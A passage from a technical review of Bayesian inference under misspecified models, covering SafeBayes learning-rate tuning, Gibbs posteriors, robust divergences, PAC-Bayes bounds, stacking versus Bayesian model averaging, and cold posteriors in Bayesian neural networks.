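with the expectation under the true distribution. If the model is correct, this holds at $\bar w = 1$, which is why hypercompression would then be so improbable. If the model is wrong, it may hold only for smaller values. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, show that a normal model with variance 1 and an unknown mean, fitted to normal data with variance 4, satisfies the condition only up to $\bar w = 1/4$. They also restate a theorem by Grünwald and Mehta: with any w below $\bar w$, the generalised posterior concentrates near the KL-nearest hypothesis, at a rate that depends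 on how much prior weight lies close to it.

### SafeBayes

The condition involves the true distribution, so the user has to estimate a suitable w from the data. SafeBayes does this in five steps:

1. Choose a list of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, $2^{-1/3}$, $2^{-2/3}$ and so on down to $2^{-8}$.
2. For each w, go through the cases in order. Before case i, compute the generalised posterior from the first i − 1 cases.
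3. Compute every candidate's log loss on case i, and average these losses using that posterior as the weights.
4. Add up the averages over all cases.
5. Choose the w with the smallest total, or the largest such w if there is a tie.

Step 3 averages the candidates' log losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice would average their probabilities first and then take the logarithm. Suppose two equally weighted candidates give the observed label probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their averaged prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69, but their average log loss is 1.20. If both candidates give 50%, both figures are 0.69. The SafeBayes total therefore penalises a posterior spread over candidates that disagree. Such a spread makes hypercompression possible. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose w by the log loss of the averaged prediction, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

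In their regression experiments with uneven noise, SafeBayes consistently chose values below 1 and had a much lower squared error than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as many cases as with a correct model, which is reasonable, since half of the cases carried almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Raising the largest number of features from 50 to 100 hardly affected SafeBayes.

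Grünwald proved in 2012 that the method finds the KL-nearest hypothesis when the ratio between any two candidates' probabilities is bounded and the prior gives enough weight to that hypothesis's neighbourhood. The proof applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes up to n, which is odd from a Bayesian point of view. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the averaging is unnecessary.

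De Heide and colleagues tested whether better priors would make SafeBayes unnecessary. They used the Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe, two priors that favour coefficients near zero. With waves of different frequencies as features and half of the points exactly at zero, both still overfitted, and their error at first grew as data accumulated. SafeBayes helped less on the Seattle temperature and London air pollution data. For the temperatures, the mean squared error was 6.04 with the SafeBayes lasso, 6.16 with the standard lasso (w = 1) and 6.53 with the horseshoe. For the air pollution, the errors were 1,142, 1,201 and 1,169, in the same order. SafeBayes thus reduced the lasso's error by 2% and 5%.

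Their evidence for logistic regression is weaker. They generated 25 features and, for each case, a hidden normal variable with mean zero that determined the log odds of the label. In about half of the cases, they set both this variable and the first feature to zero. Logistic regression had a substantially lower log loss with w = 0.125 than with w = 1, but they fixed that value rather than learning it with SafeBayes. The hidden variable is also symmetric around zero, so each label has a true probability of 50% whatever the features. Logistic regression represents this exactly when all coefficients are zero, and the prior was concentrated around zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that staying close to a good prior helps than that lowering w corrects misspecification.

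Their theory has a similar gap. They prove that some positive w satisfies the central condition for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, but they assume the model contains the correct mean of y for every input. With labels coded 0 and 1, that mean is the label probability, so a classifier that meets this assumption is correctly specified. They suspect that the condition holds more widely and leave this to future work.

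### Other ways to set the learning rate

SafeBayes is slow because it computes a posterior for every learning rate and every case. De Heide and colleagues suggest cross-validation as an alternative, although nobody had yet established whether it picks learning rates that satisfy the central condition.

Other methods have a different aim, which is to make the posterior's spread meaningful. One approach is to choose w so that credible intervals have the right coverage in repeated samples. Jewson's review lists methods of this kind by Syring and Martin and by Matsubara and co-authors, and another by Lyddon and co-authors that matches the Bayesian bootstrap, a procedure that gives the observed cases random weights. Holmes and Walker instead match the amount of information in the update. As *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains, their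 w makes the expected change from prior to posterior on the real data equal to the change that ordinary Bayes would produce if the model were true. With their measure of change, w enters as a square, so

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\text{expected change under } w=1 \text{ if the model were true}}{\text{expected change under } w=1 \text{ on the real data}}}.$$

Bissiri and colleagues also propose treating the prior as equivalent to a stated number of earlier observations, or giving w its own prior. Researchers are still studying Bayesian ways to learn w, as in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025). But Grünwald and van Ommen's results give reason not to rely on a wrong model's likelihood to correct that model.

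A single w can give every parameter the right spread only if J is a multiple of V. In large samples, the generalised posterior has covariance $V^{-1}/(wn)$, while the estimate varies from sample to sample with the sandwich covariance $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$. The two are equal only if $J = V/w$. In the straight-line hormone model with equally common readings, the intercept needs w = 1 and the slope needs w = 1.44. Using 1.44 for both would correct the slope's interval but lower the intercept's coverage from 95% to about 90%. Jewson describes two methods that avoid this problem. Giummolè and co-authors adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction, and Frazier and co-authors replace the log-likelihood with a function of its gradient and the gradient's estimated variance.

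### Replacing log loss with the cost of errors

The optimisation also works with other losses. If ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of candidate θ on one case, the minimiser is

$$\pi_\ell(\theta \mid D) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\Big(-w\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big),$$

which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior. The candidates no longer have to be probability distributions, so they can be plain decision rules.

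Jiang and Tanner (2008), in *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining*, use the classification error as the loss. Their motivating example has one feature, which is −1 or 1 with probability 12.5% each and 0 otherwise, and the label is 1 exactly when the feature is not zero. Ordinary Bayes converges to the KL-nearest logistic regression, which gives every case a 25% probability of label 1, so it always predicts 0 and is wrong 25% of the time. Another logistic regression predicts 1 only when the feature is above 0.7, which halves the error rate. In 100 typical cases, this second rule makes 12 or 13 fewer errors, so a Gibbs posterior with w = 1 multiplies its odds relative to the first rule by more than 100,000.

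The same change fixes the problem in the example with candidates at 45% and 95%. In a typical sample of 20 cases, the first candidate makes 12 errors and the second makes 8, so the Gibbs posterior with w = 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the second by $e^4$, or about 55.

Jiang and Tanner also prove a guarantee for cases with far more features than examples, without assuming that logistic regression is correct. If one feature always has a coefficient of 1 or −1 and a bounded density given the others, the method's error rate approaches that of the best linear rule whose remaining coefficients fall off exponentially when sorted by size. The gap shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The prior has to favour rules that use few features. In another of their examples, a Gibbs posterior that uses all the features has an error rate near 50% even though a perfect linear rule exists, because the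 data contain no information about most of the coefficients.

The loss can include unequal costs. In one marketing example, sending an advertisement costs 1 and a purchase brings in 100, so it is worth mailing anyone whose probability of buying is above 1%. An analyst can use a Gibbs posterior to search directly for the most profitable mailing rule, but it gives a distribution over rules, not a probability of purchase for each customer. If 70% of the posterior weight is on rules that would mail a certain customer, that customer does not necessarily have a 70% chance of buying. The analyst must also rerun the analysis when the costs change.

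### Outliers and mislabelled cases

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few cases to which a candidate assigns almost no probability can outweigh all the others. A traditional remedy is to use a distribution with heavier tails. Another is to replace the KL divergence with one that limits the influence of any single case. Jewson reviews several, including the total variation and Hellinger distances, which require an estimate of the data's density and so work only in low dimensions. The β-divergence is easier to use because minimising it is equivalent to minimising a proper score.

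One member of that family gives, up to constants, the Brier score, which never exceeds 2. Suppose two candidates predict the same label in each of 100 cases, one with a probability of 99.99% and the other with 90%, and the recorded label is the other one in two cases. The total log loss is 18.4 for the first candidate and 14.9 for the second, so ordinary Bayes favours the second. The total Brier scores are 4.0 and 5.2, so an update with the Brier score favours the first. The first is the better choice if the two labels are recording errors. If they are genuine exceptions, the first is far too confident, and an application where rare events matter may need the log loss.

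A proper score still leads to the true parameters if the model is correct, though it usually needs more data than log loss. If the model is wrong, different scores lead to different parameters, so choosing a score partly means choosing what to estimate.

### The scale of the loss

The log loss has a fixed scale because probabilities must add up to one. Other losses have no such constraint. In the sample of 20 cases where one candidate makes four fewer errors, the odds in its favour are multiplied by 55 when the loss has weight w = 1, by 1.5 when w = 0.1 and by about $2\times10^{17}$ when w = 10, although the data and the best candidate stay the same.

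The user therefore has to tune w before the posterior's uncertainty is meaningful. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) sets the demanding standard that the user should be prepared to offer bets at the odds the posterior implies. In simple cases, w has a natural value. With squared error, a normal prior and data of variance σ², Bissiri and colleagues' method of equating the expected losses from the prior and from one observation gives w = 1/(2σ²), the value that ordinary Bayes would use with normal noise. Classification error has no such standard model to supply a value. Jiang and Tanner treat w as a constant that the user sets, by cross-validation if necessary.

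### Isolating a suspect part of the model

When people trust most of a model but distrust one component, changing the whole update would weaken the trusted parts too. Modular or "cut" inference instead lets information flow from the trusted parts to the suspect component but not back.

*Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to data from several classes when the class labels are uncertain. Its main application is to type Ia supernovae, whose brightness astronomers use to measure how the universe has expanded. Future surveys will confirm the type of only about 1% of the objects they observe, and the objects that aren't type Ia supernovae are hard to model.

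In a full Bayesian analysis, a bad model of these other objects does harm in two ways. It distorts the class probabilities of all objects, because every class appears in the denominator of Bayes' theorem. It also contributes its own likelihood to any parameters that the classes share. The modular method blocks both routes:

1. Obtain class probabilities from a separate classifier, and keep them fixed.
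2. Draw a class for every object from these probabilities.
3. Discard the objects that were drawn as members of a suspect class, and compute an ordinary posterior from the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the posteriors with equal weights.

The method depends on the classifier's calibration. Let z be the measurements used in the final analysis and u any further measurements that help to identify the class. The fixed probability $q_k$ of class k has to satisfy

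$$\mathbb{E}[q_k(u,z)\mid z] = P(\text{class } k \mid z).$$

The probabilities can be wrong for individual objects as long as the errors average out among objects with the same z. Autenrieth and colleagues prove that the posterior then converges to the values it would reach if the true classes were known. These are the true values if the trusted part of the model is correct.

They illustrated this with 5,000 simulated cases from three classes. The fitted model gave the classes a shared mean and treated one class's skewed distribution as normal. Full Bayes estimated the mean badly. Fixing the class probabilities reduced the error, and discarding the suspect class as well removed it. A classifier that used only u was more accurate than one that used only z (66.4% compared with 55.0%), but it led to a biased result because it violated the calibration condition.

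The method also recovered the correct cosmology from about 5,000 simulated type Ia supernovae mixed with other objects. This was a favourable test, since the model of the type Ia supernovae was exactly right and the labelled training cases were representative. Real labelled supernovae may not be representative, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

None of these repairs automatically tells the user how well the resulting classifier will perform. PAC-Bayes bounds do, and they don't need a true model. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let R(θ) be the true error rate of candidate θ and $R_n(\theta)$ its error rate on n independent training cases. Fix the prior π and the learning rate w before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over the candidates satisfies

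$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[R_n] + \frac{D(q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{wn} + \frac{w}{8}.$$

The left side is the average true error rate of rules drawn at random from q. The first term on the right is their average error rate on the training data. In the second term, the KL divergence penalizes moving q away from the prior to fit the data, and ln(1/δ) grows with the level of confidence required. The last term covers the chance difference between training error and true error. Because the bound holds for every q at once, the user may choose q after seeing the data.

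For a fixed w, the same optimisation that produced Bayes' theorem shows that the q minimising the right side is the Gibbs posterior for classification error. Bissiri and colleagues note that the formula is the same but stress that its purpose differs, because a distribution that minimises a bound need not represent anyone's beliefs.

Suppose there are 1,000 rules with equal prior weight, 1,000 training cases and δ = 5%. If q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is 6.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With w = 0.28, a rule with a training error of 10% has a true error rate of at most about 17%. With w = 1, the bound would be 23.5%, because the last term alone is 12.5 percentage points. Like the Occam's Razor bound, the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees almost nothing about the lucky classifier in Grünwald and Langford's example.

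A weighted majority vote can have up to twice the error rate of a randomly drawn rule. The bound does not cover the accuracy of label probabilities, and it assumes that future cases come from the same population as the training cases.

### Which failure each repair addresses

| Failure | Repair | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credible intervals have the wrong width | Tune w for coverage, or adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood | One w cannot correct every parameter |
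| The posterior stays on lucky or overly complex candidates | Use w below 1, for example with SafeBayes | Slower learning, and little direct evidence for classifiers |
| The KL-nearest hypothesis has a high error rate | Use a Gibbs posterior for errors or costs | No label probabilities, and an arbitrary scale |
| A few outliers or wrong labels dominate | Use a robust divergence | Genuine rare cases also lose influence |
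| One component of a larger model is wrong | Use modular inference | Needs suitably calibrated class probabilities and discards data |

Changing the loss or the learning rate does not help when the model contains no good classifier. The straight-line hormone model, for example, still needs the squared reading as a second feature.

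## Averaging models and combining them

The straight-line hormone model contains no good classifier, but a mixture of its members can classify well. One such mixture combines three very steep logistic curves. The first gives illness a probability near 1 at low readings and near 0 elsewhere, the second is near 1 only at high readings, and the third is near 1 everywhere. If low, normal and high readings are equally common, the best mixture gives these curves equal weight, so its probability of illness is 67% at low and high readings and 33% at normal ones. The true figures are 90% and 10%, so the mixture is underconfident. But its labels are the best possible, with an error rate of 10% instead of 37%, and its log loss is 0.47 instead of 0.66.

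Bayesian averaging doesn't find this mixture, however much data it has, because the posterior concentrates on the flat line.

### Which model is true and which blend predicts best

Model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, as if exactly one of them were true. Model combination instead chooses the weights so that the mixture predicts well. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes averaging as "soft model selection", because the weights stay spread out only while there is too little data to tell the models apart.

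Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is also a classifier that labels the points inside it "o". An equal vote among the three is always right. But the posterior concentrates on the circle with the lowest error rate, so Bayesian averaging becomes less accurate as the training set grows. Minka notes that this happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%.

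With error rates that close, chance determines the weights long before the real difference does. Suppose two such classifiers disagree on 20% of cases and the model assumes a noise rate of 20%. Each disagreement moves the log odds between them up or down by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. After 1,000 cases the log odds have a standard deviation of about 20, so one classifier usually has nearly all the weight even though the two are almost equally good.

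### A fair coin and two wrong models

Bayesian model averaging can put nearly all the weight on one wrong model even when a mixture of the models is exactly right. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two equally wrong models, the log odds between the models wander at random. If the models give heads a probability of 0.3 and 0.7, an equal mixture gives the correct probability of 0.5. But each toss moves the log odds by about 0.85, so after 100 tosses their standard deviation is about 8.5. A sample with 55 heads, for example, gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 0.7 model, and the posterior predictive probability of heads is then about 0.7.

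About 37% of samples are at least this lopsided. Either model alone has an expected log loss of 0.780 per toss, compared with 0.693 for the equal mixture. A predictive check would reveal the error, because a coin with a 70% probability of heads would give 55 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about one time in a thousand.

Evolutionary biologists face this problem when they compare possible family trees of species. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) describes an analysis in which Bayesian inference becomes increasingly certain of a wrong tree as the data grow. This happens when the trees are nearly equally correct, or equally incorrect, and the dataset is very large. New priors on branch lengths improved the results. In the coin example, no prior on the two models would help for long, because its influence stays fixed while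 the log odds keep wandering.

### Experiments with averaged classifiers

In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Pedro Domingos (1997) applied averaging to sets of classification rules learned from different subsets of the training data, and found it less accurate than simpler ways of combining the sets. He also used it to find rules for trading foreign currency, where averaging over all possible rules typically gave the same result as using the single best one. In both cases, averaging gave the models very unequal weights even when their accuracies differed little.

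Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, compared Bayesian averaging with partitioning, which splits the training data among the models, and with bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and gives each one vote. Averaging had consistently higher error rates, which he attributed to overfitting. Some of his results appear in slides for Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. Over 26 datasets, average accuracy was 76.9% for a single model, 78.7% for bagging and 76.6% for Bayesian averaging. Bagging was more accurate than averaging on 19 datasets, less accurate on five and equal on two.

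Monteith and colleagues calculated how the weights become so unequal. If one classifier is right in 95 of 100 training cases and another in 94, the likelihood of the first is 17 times as high. With 1,000 cases and the same error rates, the ratio would be over 2 trillion. The lowest training error is often partly due to luck, so giving that classifier so much weight favours overfitting.

Minka replied that Domingos's results were not surprising. He argued that the only flaw in Bayesian averaging is the belief that it is a method for combining models. He cited an earlier paper by Domingos (1997), *Why does bagging work?*, as evidence that combining models works by enlarging the set of available classifiers. The three hormone curves succeed in the same way. In his study of rule induction, Domingos instead argued that combining models works because voting among many of them reduces variance.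 Both explanations could be true, and average benchmark results are not enough to tell them apart.

Minka also proposed a Bayesian way to combine models by treating the mixtures themselves as the candidates. The posterior then concentrates on the best mixture instead of the best member. Monteith and colleagues tested a simple version on 50 datasets. They trained ten decision trees, formed 59,049 weightings of the trees' votes, and computed a posterior over these weightings. They also tested boosting, which trains members in sequence and concentrates on the cases that earlier members got wrong.

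| Method | Average accuracy on 50 datasets |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 82.4% |
| Bayesian averaging of ten trees | 81.6% |
| Bagging | 82.8% |
| Boosting | 83.6% |
| Bayesian combination of ten trees | 83.9% |

Bayesian combination's lead was statistically significant against only two of the other four methods, and it beat boosting by 0.3 percentage points. Two datasets account for about 70% of the gap between averaging and bagging. On one of them, averaging was 31.2% accurate, while a single tree was 56.0% accurate. Even if averaging put all its weight on one of the ten trees, it should have been about as accurate as a single tree, so something else probably went wrong. Without these two datasets, averaging is about as accurate as a single tree and only 0.4 points behind bagging. But it is still 1.5 points behind Bayesian combination, so Minka's main point still holds.

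Other work is more favourable to averaging. Freund and colleagues, in *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, studied weights that fall exponentially with training error, as in a Gibbs posterior. They showed that the averaged prediction is much more stable than that of the best single hypothesis. If the classifier may abstain, the predictions it makes are very reliable, and it abstains about as often as the best hypothesis makes errors. *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging* (2006) argues that averaging does better when labels are noisy, the training sample is biased or there are many classes. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on the problem and on how quickly the weights become unequal.

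### Stacking

Stacking chooses the mixture weights directly. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992, and early versions mostly combined point predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions and to any proper score. With log loss and K models $M_1,\ldots,M_K$, the method has three steps:

1. For every case i and every model, compute the posterior from all the other cases. Record the probability $p_{k,-i}$ that model k then gives to the label $y_i$.
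2. Find the weights $v_1,\ldots,v_K$, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,p_{k,-i}.$$

3. Fit each model to all the data and predict with $\sum_k v_k\,p(y\mid x,D,M_k)$.

For the sample with 55 heads, stacking assigns the 0.7 model a weight of 62.5%, and the mixture gives heads a probability of 55%. With more tosses, both weights approach 50%.

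The first step needs held-out predictions because a model that had memorised the training labels would give each of them a probability near one, so weights based on its fit to those labels would heavily favour it. Computing these predictions exactly would require fitting each model n times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once, draw parameter values from its posterior, and weight each draw by one over the probability it gives to $y_i$, which removes the influence of case i. Because a few draws can receive very large weights, Yao and colleagues smooth the largest 20% of the weights and refit the model for any case where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is unreliable.

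Their simplest experiment uses normal data with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1, and eight candidates with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. Averaging converges to the candidate with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08. A mixture with 60% of the weight on that candidate and 40% on the one with mean 4 has a divergence of about 0.01. No mixture matches the truth exactly, but stacking gets much closer than averaging.

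Duplicate models also affect the two methods differently. In a sample of 15 with a mean of 3.4, the posterior odds of the candidate with mean 3 against the one with mean 4 are about 4.5 to 1. Adding four more copies of the candidate with mean 4 would shift the odds in favor of that mean, because each copy has its own prior weight. The copies don't change the stacked prediction, because they add no new mixtures.

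Yao and colleagues then simulated regressions with 15 predictors. When each model contained only one predictor, so that every model was wrong, stacking generally predicted best. Bayesian averaging did better than choosing a single model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew. In another experiment, the largest model was correct. Most methods found it in large samples, but Bayesian averaging did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors for the coefficients. Making such a prior ten times wider can divide a model's posterior probability by about ten while hardly changing its predictions. Enough data should overcome the effect of the priors here, since the correct model was among the candidates.

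*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking by proving that, under some conditions, choosing predictions by their leave-one-out score is asymptotically Bayes optimal even if the true model is not among the candidates. In small samples, however, the stacking weights can be unstable. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than about five cases per parameter. Even so, stacking did better in one small-sample experiment than a full Bayesian mixture model, which estimates the weights and parameters together and took about 30 times as long.

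Stacking by log loss can still raise the error rate. It would do so with Grünwald and Langford's three classifiers, because their equal mixture has a lower log loss than any one of them but makes more errors. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) defines the goal of stacking as the best mixture for a specified utility, so a user who knows how serious each kind of error is can choose the weights on that basis instead.

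### Why disagreement helps

Stacking works with a short list of fitted models. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, examines the same problem for a posterior over all the parameters of one model. For any distribution q over the parameters, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

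The left side is the log loss of the mixture, which matters for prediction. The right side is the average log loss of its members. The ordinary posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected value of the right side, and this bound is no lower when the members' errors cancel out. The average is lowest when all the weight is on the best single candidate, and the posterior converges to that weighting. Masegosa proves that this limit also gives the lowest mixture loss only if no mixture beats the best candidate, as when the model is correct.

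In the coin example, the average log loss of the members is 0.780 whatever the weights, so it gives no reason to prefer an equal mixture. Masegosa uses a tighter inequality, which subtracts a term for disagreement:

$$\text{mixture loss}\;\le\;\text{average loss}-\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\!\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\sim q}\,p_\theta(y\mid x)}{2\max_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)^2}\right].$$

For the coin, the subtracted term is largest when the weights are equal, and it then lowers the bound to 0.740. An even tighter bound gives 0.717, and the mixture's actual loss is 0.693. Disagreement therefore helps only as far as it outweighs any loss of accuracy in the individual members.

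To learn from data, Masegosa replaces both terms with their averages over the training cases and adds the KL divergence from the prior, divided by n. The full bound also contains a quantity that depends on the unknown true distribution. This quantity doesn't affect which q is best, but the user cannot compute a guarantee without knowing it.

He tested the method on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of 20 hidden units. The tasks were to classify an image and to predict its lower half from its upper half. The disagreement term generally lowered the log loss on test data compared with standard approximate Bayesian inference, and the tighter version lowered it further. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where none of the approximate posteriors beat a single MAP network. Small ensembles did best. Their members started from identical parameters and were trained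 on the same data in the same order, so only the new term could make them differ.

This is good evidence that the term produces useful disagreement, but the baseline was a single network. Deep ensembles, whose members usually start from different random parameters, produce disagreement without the term. Masegosa suggests this may be one reason they predict so well.

### Posteriors built for prediction

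A more direct approach is to put the mixture's own loss into the optimisation that produces Bayes' theorem:

$$\min_q\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big]+D(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

Masegosa cites earlier work on this idea under the name "direct loss minimisation". It gives up the premise in Bissiri and colleagues' argument that the loss of q is the average loss of its candidates. For the sample with 55 heads in 100 tosses and equal prior weights, the methods compare as follows:

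| Method | Weight on the 0.7 model | Predicted probability of heads | Expected log loss on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 99.98% | 70% | 0.780 |
| Masegosa's first disagreement term | 73% | 59% | 0.710 |
| Direct loss minimisation | 62% | 55% | 0.698 |
| Stacking | 62.5% | 55% | 0.698 |
| Best possible mixture | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |

Jewson's 2026 review describes the field as new and fast-moving, and lists papers by Lai and Yao (2024), Shen and co-authors (2025) and McLatchie and co-authors (2025) as predictive extensions of the optimisation.

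These methods do the opposite of SafeBayes, which is designed to concentrate on the best single candidate. Masegosa argues that such concentration is the main reason Bayesian predictions are suboptimal under misspecification. This difference comes mostly from their goals. Grünwald and van Ommen wanted a low squared error, while someone who needs only a low log loss has reason to seek a good mixture.

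A posterior built for prediction is also harder to interpret. In one of Masegosa's illustrations, a linear regression assumes less noise than the data contain, and his method compensates by widening the posterior for the intercept, which gives the predictions a more realistic spread. Because this extra width stands in for the missing noise, it does not mean that the intercept is uncertain, and it would not shrink with more data.

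## Bayesian neural networks as classifiers

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each one. Its posterior predictive is an average over every possible setting of thousands or millions of weights. Such an average would be easy to compute over two or three candidates, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so the predictions use an approximation. If they are poor, the approximation may be inaccurate, or the exact posterior may itself be poor because the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

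### Approximating the posterior

Let

$$U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta) - \ln p(\theta).$$

The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)}$, so weights with a low U are probable. Sampling methods draw weight settings from this distribution and average their predictions. The most accurate sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It simulates a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is U, and accepts or rejects each new position so that errors in the simulation do not bias the result. Even HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Izmailov and co-authors ran HMC on modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using all the training data at every step and hundreds of specialised processors.

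Stochastic-gradient samplers are much cheaper. The simplest repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\,\nabla\tilde U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi,$$

where $\tilde U$ is an estimate of U from a small batch of data, ε is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient descent. The method leaves out the accept-or-reject step, so the batches and the finite step size both introduce errors. Its samples also tend to be too similar. According to Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, deep ensembles usually do better when training time is no concern. Their remedy is to write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during sampling, which makes the sampler explore more widely. Multiplying the matrices together afterwards keeps the cost of prediction the same.

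Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the member q with the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior. The most common family, mean-field, gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, so it leaves out all correlations between weights.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them, with the inverse of U's curvature as its covariance. It ignores any other regions of good weights. The full curvature matrix of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so users keep only part of it. A recent method scales such normal approximations to large networks by allowing spread only along weight changes that leave the training predictions almost unchanged.

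Last-layer methods need even less computation. They train a network in the usual way, freeze everything except the final layer, and treat that layer as a Bayesian logistic regression on the features the network computes. This leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, the classifier will be equally confident about both.

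### The cold posterior effect

In 2020, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that deliberately distorting the posterior improved its predictions. They sampled from

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto e^{-U(\theta)/T},$$

where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower values concentrate it on the most probable weights. At T = 0.1, the result is the same as if every training case had occurred ten times and the prior had also been raised to the tenth power.

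Their main experiment used ResNet-20, a small image network, and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For each temperature they averaged 27 sampled networks. Accuracy and log loss on the test images were much better below T = 0.1 than at T = 1. A single network from ordinary training was 92.22% accurate. The average beat it at T = 0.0001 but did worse at T = 1. A second experiment classified film reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

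Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler caused the benefit from cooling. When data come from the prior and the model themselves, the exact posterior at T = 1 gives the best predictions on average, so any benefit from cooling must be due to the approximation. On such synthetic data, with networks of one to three layers, both their sampler and HMC did best at T = 1. In the image experiment, cooling helped at every batch size from 32 to 256. They estimated that even an infinite number of networks at T = 1 would have a log loss of 0.341, still worse than at lower temperatures. These checks make sampling error an unlikely main cause, although the comparison with HMC used very small networks.

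They then found evidence against the prior. A network drawn from it typically gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks had lower optimal temperatures.

Researchers had sharpened the posterior before the practice had a name. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight earlier papers that did so, one of them because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

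### Cooling and tempering

Some of those papers had raised only the likelihood to the power 1/T, which is the generalised update with a learning rate w above 1. Wenzel and colleagues raised the prior to this power as well. Researchers now often call the first method tempering and the second cooling.

Suppose that a weight has a standard normal prior, and that its likelihood is proportional to a normal density with mean 2 and variance 1. The three posteriors are then:

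| Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Tempered, T = 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.30 |

Cooling and tempering both reduce the posterior's spread, but only tempering moves its centre towards the data. With normal priors, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered one whose prior variance has been multiplied by T (Aitchison, 2020, *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*). Here, tempering with a prior variance of 0.1 would give the second row of the table.

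### Labels that carry more evidence than the model assumes

Aitchison's explanation is that the usual likelihood undercounts the evidence in carefully selected datasets. Suppose S people label every image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If the model gives one person's label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is $p^S$. For example, if five people each have an 80% chance of saying "cat", all five will say it 33% of the time. The correct likelihood for an image in the dataset is therefore the usual one raised to the power S, which is tempering with T = 1/S.

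In simulations, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S when the model ignored the selection, and it was 1 when the model included it. Aitchison also tested the idea on real images:

- He trained on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for which about 50 people had each provided a label, and tested on the usual training images. With a single label per image, tempering helped greatly. With all the labels, it helped far less.
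- He took two sets of galaxy images, one random and one containing the images on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the log loss and error rate by a factor of about three on the selected images, but by only about 20% on the random ones.
- When he added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels, the benefit of low temperatures disappeared and eventually reversed.

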